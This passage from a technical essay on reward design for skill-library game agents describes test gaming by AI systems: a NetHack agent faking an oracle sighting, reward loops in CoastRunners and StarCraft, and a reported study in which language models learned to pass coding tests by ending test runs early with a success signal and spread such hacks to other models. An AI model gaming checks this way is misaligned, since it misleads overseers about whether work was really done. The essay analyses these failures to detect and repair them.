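Klissarov and colleagues report that an agent trained only on the oracle task never finds the oracle, so it gets no reward to learn from. An agent trained only on Motif's reward plays well enough to meet a yellow mold, but gets no reward for seeing an oracle. Combining the rewards gave the agent both the ability to carry out the trick and an incentive to do so. Motif's reward may also have taught one of the steps directly, since two of its most highly rated messages offer the agent a corpse to eat. The researchers also weighted the rewards in a way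 that favoured the trick, multiplying the task reward by 10 and Motif's by 0.1.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which rewards lead to acceptable behaviour separately but to unacceptable behaviour when combined. The description fits what they observed, but the oracle test was already wrong before it was combined with the other reward. It looked harmless only because agents trained on it alone were too weak to pass it by any route.

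Other results support this reading. When Klissarov and colleagues built Motif's reward with smaller language models, the agents found the oracle much less consistently, so better guidance probably also led to more hacking. When they reworded the prompt, mainly by asking the model to comment on its uncertainty and by replacing "description" with "message", the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Motif still solved the task, though less often, after they corrected the test so that success during a hallucination did not count, so the intended solution was achievable but harder than the false one.

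*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, retells this case with a success rate of 40%, but the original paper reports about 30%.

Each skill added to a library lets the agent reach situations that the older completion tests may not have been designed to handle. A test that passed an audit in the first week can therefore become exploitable by the third, even though nobody has changed it.

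### A stone mined over and over

Rewards can also fail together even when every completion test is correct. The following hypothetical example applies the rules that Bornemann and colleagues published for CODE-SHARP to a situation they do not report.

The target is a stone pickaxe. The agent has a wood pickaxe and one piece of wood, and it is standing next to some stone, out of range of its crafting table. It mines a stone and receives the mining skill's reward. The next missing item is a table, so the agent has to walk back to the trees and collect more wood. Suppose it completes a skill every 15 steps from then on.

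The agent could instead put the stone back on the ground. The condition "1 stone" then fails, so CODE-SHARP's rule makes mining the active skill again, and the agent earns another reward for picking up the same stone. With a reward of 1 each time, a discount factor of 0.99 and the first payment counted as immediate, the two courses of action are worth:

- mining and placing, one payment every two steps: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3
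- continuing towards the pickaxe, one payment every 15 steps: 1 + γ¹⁵ + γ³⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁵) ≈ 7.1

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Actions.** Mining and placing take one action each, and the agent holds only one stone. With two, placing one would not make the condition fail.
- **Discounting.** The value of 0.99 is the one that the designers of Craftax used for their own agents.
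- **Size of the reward.** CODE-SHARP pays more for skills with low success rates, but this hardly helps here. A skill that succeeds half the time pays 2 per success, which is still about 1 per attempt.
- **Length of the loop.** The system draws a new target after 200 steps without progress, and the example assumes that each new stone counts as progress. If the loop had to end after 200 steps, it would still be worth about 43.5.

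The agent would also have to discover the loop, and there is some evidence that it did not. In the Craftax-Classic evaluation, CODE-SHARP's agent never placed a stone, although the researchers tested this with only one of its skills. In the full game, the agent scored well on the crafting benchmark, which it could not have done if it were stuck in such a loop.

The fault in this design is that it rewards the agent every time for something the agent can undo. Each part makes sense separately. The agent does mine a stone each time, and the rule that sends it back to mining also lets it recover when it has spent a material by accident.

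Real agents have found similar loops. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had rechargeable shields. The agents learned to let the shields recharge so they could damage them again.

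### Removing the gain with potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of extra reward that cannot create such a loop. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how far the agent has progressed. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 1 when the agent holds a stone and 0 otherwise, mining the stone earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and placing it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. Placing comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.99. Mining and then placing the stone is therefore worth 0 in total, and the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

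The same cancellation happens along any route, because each state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. In the discounted total, only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for all policies. Adding F to a task reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and badly chosen potentials can only slow learning.

The agent still needs an incentive to use the stone. If making the pickaxe consumed the stone and the potential fell back to 0, the agent would receive a reward of −1 for that step. The potential has to keep rising along the chain, for example to 2 for a stone pickaxe, so that making the pickaxe earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98.

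Potential-based rewards don't specify what the agent should finally achieve, which is a problem for CODE-SHARP because it has no task reward. If all its skill rewards took this form, every policy would be equally good. A workable compromise might keep the ordinary reward for the target skill and convert only the rewards for its prerequisites to potential-based form. The potential would then depend on the target, which the policy cannot see because its input identifies only the active skill. The scaling of rewards by success rate would also have to change, because the potentials cancel only if each state's potential is the same when the agent enters and leaves it.

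A cruder repair is to reward each prerequisite only once per target. Another is to divide the reward for a repeated message by the cube of its count, as Motif does, which would limit the stone loop's total reward to 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … ≈ 1.2 points. Both rules also reduce the reward for legitimate repetition, such as mining several stones for a furnace.

### Separate policies and shared networks

Suppose the reward for one skill is wrong and the agent has learned to exploit it. If each skill has its own network, as in Plan4MC's manipulation skills, the faulty reward changes only that network. The error harms other skills only indirectly, because they start from the state the faulty skill leaves behind.

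When skills share one goal-conditioned network, training on a faulty reward changes weights that all of them use. In ARM-FM and CODE-SHARP, similar wording helps useful behaviour carry over between skills. For the same reason, an agent that has learned to "kill" a zombie by walking away from it might start doing the same with skeletons, even if the test for skeletons is correct. The correct test would counteract this only as often as the agent practises the skeleton skill.

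Full separation also has a drawback, since MaestroMotif collapsed with separate output layers. A simple, direct way to test whether errors spread would be to insert a known error into one skill's reward, train both kinds of agent, and measure how the remaining skills change. The published results for the seven cases do not include this comparison.

The nearest evidence comes from language models that write code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first gave four models synthetic documents about the testing environment, then trained them with GRPO to write programs that pass a set of tests. A program could pass without solving its problem, for instance by ending the test run early with a signal that means success. All four models learned to use such tricks during training.

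Hu and colleagues then had two of these models write plans in ordinary language for other models to follow. Both put the tricks into their plans, although they had been trained only to write code. Given one model's plans and a single attempt at each problem, Llama 3.3 70B produced a confirmed hack on 16.0% of problems held back from training, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13.3% and Claude Opus 5 on 0.2%. All three rates were below 1% with the other model's plans and zero with plans from a model that had not learned to hack.

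So hacking learned in one role carried over to another in the same network. Hu and colleagues based their set-up on *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues observed misaligned reasoning behind answers that looked safe. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Hadida and colleagues, who found that a model's tendency to obscure its reasoning can generalise to tasks it was not trained on.

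These experiments make it plausible that a fault in one skill of a game agent could spread to others through a shared network, but they cannot show how large the effect would be. A language model starts with a general understanding of tests and how to get around them, whereas a Craftax policy trained from scratch has none, so a fault would have to spread through similar inputs and movements.

### Copying from stored examples

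Errors can also spread without shared weights. When a language model writes a new entry for CODE-SHARP's library, its prompt contains all the existing entries, so it can copy an error from an earlier completion test into the new one. This may partly explain why several tests counted a vanished creature as killed, though the language model could also have made the same mistake independently each time.

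Hu and colleagues measured this kind of copying by showing unaffected models ten programs from a hacking model, all written for other problems and accepted by the faulty tests. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced hacks in 84.9% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5 is a strong coder, so its low rate probably reflects a tendency to avoid hacks rather than a lack of ability.

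They also worked out when hacks multiply as models learn from one another's accepted programs. If the share of hacks is small, it changes at each round by the factor

R = k θ₁ / u₀.

- k is the number of example programs that a model sees.
- θ₁ is the probability that it produces a hack when exactly one of the examples is a hack.
- u₀ is the probability that it passes the tests when none of them is.

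If a share x of accepted programs are hacks and each prompt contains k examples, about kx of all prompts contain a hack. A fraction θ₁ of those prompts lead to another hack. Dividing by u₀, the fraction of problems the model solves, gives the new share of hacks among accepted programs, which is R = kθ₁/u₀ times the old share. With five examples and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 0.625 for a model that solves 80% of its problems, so hacks die out. For a model that solves 40%, R is 1.25, and they spread.

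Hacks therefore spread most easily where genuine solutions are rare, which in a skill library means among the newest and hardest skills. In some of the experiments with hard problems, hacks persisted long after their original source was gone. In one series, the hacks became more common, and so did code comments justifying them, which also grew more persuasive.

### What a false success does to later skills

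Dharna and colleagues describe a false success that blocked later steps in training VPT, a Minecraft agent that OpenAI built in 2022. VPT first learned from videos of people playing and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. Clicking an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment made the item appear in the inventory without being crafted. The agent could not use this phantom item, but the reward function counted it. An agent that got a crafting table this way therefore could not use it to make a wooden pickaxe. The researchers thought this was the main reason training failed to produce even the prerequisites for a pickaxe.

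A version of VPT that had also trained on the first few minutes of human games avoided this error. It was already good at making real tables, and only real tables, not phantom ones, led to further rewards. This protection works only if the rewards of later steps reach the earlier skill, so nothing would correct the error in a library whose skills train separately.

A completion test in a skill library usually has three uses. It triggers the reward, it tells the selector to move on, and it supplies the recorded success rate. One wrong test therefore gives wrong information to the policy, the selector and whatever maintains the library. The consequences depend on the design:

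| System | Likely result of a false success |
|---|---|
| SCALAR | The agent moves on without the item. The false successes also enter the records from which GPT-5 corrects the skill's description, so the description may come to omit real requirements. |
| CODE-SHARP | Later skills check their own conditions, so the agent returns to the faulty skill and may collect its reward again. |
| Voyager | The library stores the faulty program, and later programs call it. |

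CODE-SHARP's separate conditions are a safeguard because passing the mining test isn't enough to let the agent start on a stone pickaxe. But they would not have detected the nonexistent table if the condition had read the same inventory as the test.

False successes also make a skill less likely to be repaired, because CODE-SHARP selects skills for revision with a probability proportional to their measured failure rate. If a skill succeeds 15% of the time but its completion test records success 95% of the time, it is 17 times less likely to be selected than it should be. Even if it is selected, the revision may not alter the completion test.

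In a chain, a wrong success test does more damage than the skill's failure rate alone, because the selector doesn't retry failures that the test reports as successes. Suppose a chain has five skills with reported success rates of 98%, but one of them really succeeds only 60% of the time. The predicted success rate for the chain is 0.98⁵ ≈ 90%, and the real one is 0.98⁴ × 0.6 ≈ 55%. With a correct test and one retry for that skill, it would be 0.98⁴ × 0.84 ≈ 77%. The formal guarantees for chains of skills don't cover this problem, since they assume the tests are correct.

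The number of skills an error affects depends on where it occurs in the chain. In CODE-SHARP's chain for making a stone pickaxe, collecting wood is a direct or indirect prerequisite for placing a table, making a wood pickaxe, mining stone and making the stone pickaxe. No other skill in the chain depends on making the stone pickaxe.

### Reading and repairing the tests

The same structure makes faults easier to find and fix than in a single reward for the whole game. Most completion tests are a line or two of code, which a person who knows the game can read in seconds. Other skills refer to a test by name, so correcting it once fixes it for all of them. All the errors found in the audit of CODE-SHARP came from one misunderstanding about creatures. The error in NetHack's oracle task could also be fixed by adding one condition.

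CODE-SHARP can change a skill's prerequisites without retraining. But changing the skill's completion test changes the reward, so the policy still has to unlearn what it learned from the old test.

Such checks could follow the method of Hu and colleagues, who ran every program through a second, stricter set of tests that worked in a different way. They confirmed a hack only if the program contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. For a game skill, the second test could use different evidence from the first. For killing a zombie, one test might check whether the zombie has disappeared, and the other whether the agent's last blow reduced its health to zero. Comparing the two tests' results episode by episode would also reveal errors that cancel out in overall success rates.

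They also tried using language models as reviewers. Asking the coder to check its own work reduced hacking for every model, but most still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers did better, and several let through almost no hacks, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers were easier to fool when they knew that a program had passed the ordinary tests, so a language model that judges new skills should probably assess the code before seeing their reported success rates.

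Reading tests one at a time would not reveal the stone loop, because the fault isn't in any single test. To find such loops, an auditor has to check whether the agent can easily undo each rewarded achievement and earn the reward again. Fixing one fault may also only expose the next. After the StarCraft researchers stopped rewarding repeated damage to shields, their agents found a way to break the simulator.

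### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Some faults are omissions. SCALAR's skill rewards, for instance, do not penalise an agent for using up materials that a later skill will need. Listing every such side effect by hand is hopeless in an open-ended world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a general substitute: an extra reward for remaining able to do other things afterwards. For a state s in which the current task ends, it is

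extra reward = β Σᵢ F(i) · E[ γ^Nᵢ(s) ].

- Each i is a possible future task, which consists of reaching one particular state.
- F(i) is the probability of that task. The paper makes all possible goal states equally likely.
- Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy would need to reach the goal from s.
- β sets the importance of future tasks. The researchers choose the highest value that still lets the agent complete the current one.

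While the task is still running, the agent receives the same quantity multiplied by 1 − γ.

Suppose an agent in Craftax has one piece of iron, and a possible future task is to make an iron pickaxe. If the agent keeps the iron, it might need 20 more steps, so this task contributes 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 before weighting. If it spends the iron on a sword and has to find more, it might need 200 steps, and the contribution falls to 0.13. If there is no more iron, the contribution is 0. The harder a side effect is to undo, the larger the penalty. A simpler method, which rewards only the ability to return to the starting state, can't make this distinction once a task requires something irreversible. If the agent has to break eggs for an omelette, it already can't return to the starting state, so the method doesn't penalize it further for burning down the kitchen.

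The extra reward also gives the agent an unwanted incentive to stop others from closing off options. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a person is about to eat some food. No future task can involve the food once it is eaten, so the agent has an incentive to take it away. To prevent this, they compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. They then value each future task according to whichever agent would need more steps to complete it, replacing Nᵢ(s) with the larger of the two step counts. If the person would have eaten the food under the default policy, the imaginary agent can't use it either, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

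Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without randomness. In small gridworlds, an agent using the full method avoided both side effects and interference, while one without the default policy interfered. Craftax and Minecraft are random, so the proof doesn't apply to them, and they have far too many states for the exact method, which considers every state as a goal.

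Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default policy to the designer, and that choice is particularly difficult in survival games. An agent that does nothing in Craftax eventually starves or is killed. From then on, the imaginary agent can reach no goal, so no future task counts and the extra reward no longer discourages any side effect. The default would have to include eating, drinking and self-defence, which are themselves skills that somebody has to define and train.

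A skill library offers a shorter list of future tasks, namely its own skills, and their value estimates could replace the step counts. A designer could then reward the wood-collecting skill for leaving the agent able to perform the others. But those estimates come from the skills' own rewards. If the zombie skill rewards walking away, its value estimate will be too high wherever a zombie is easy to lose sight of, and this version of the remedy would train every other skill to finish in those places.
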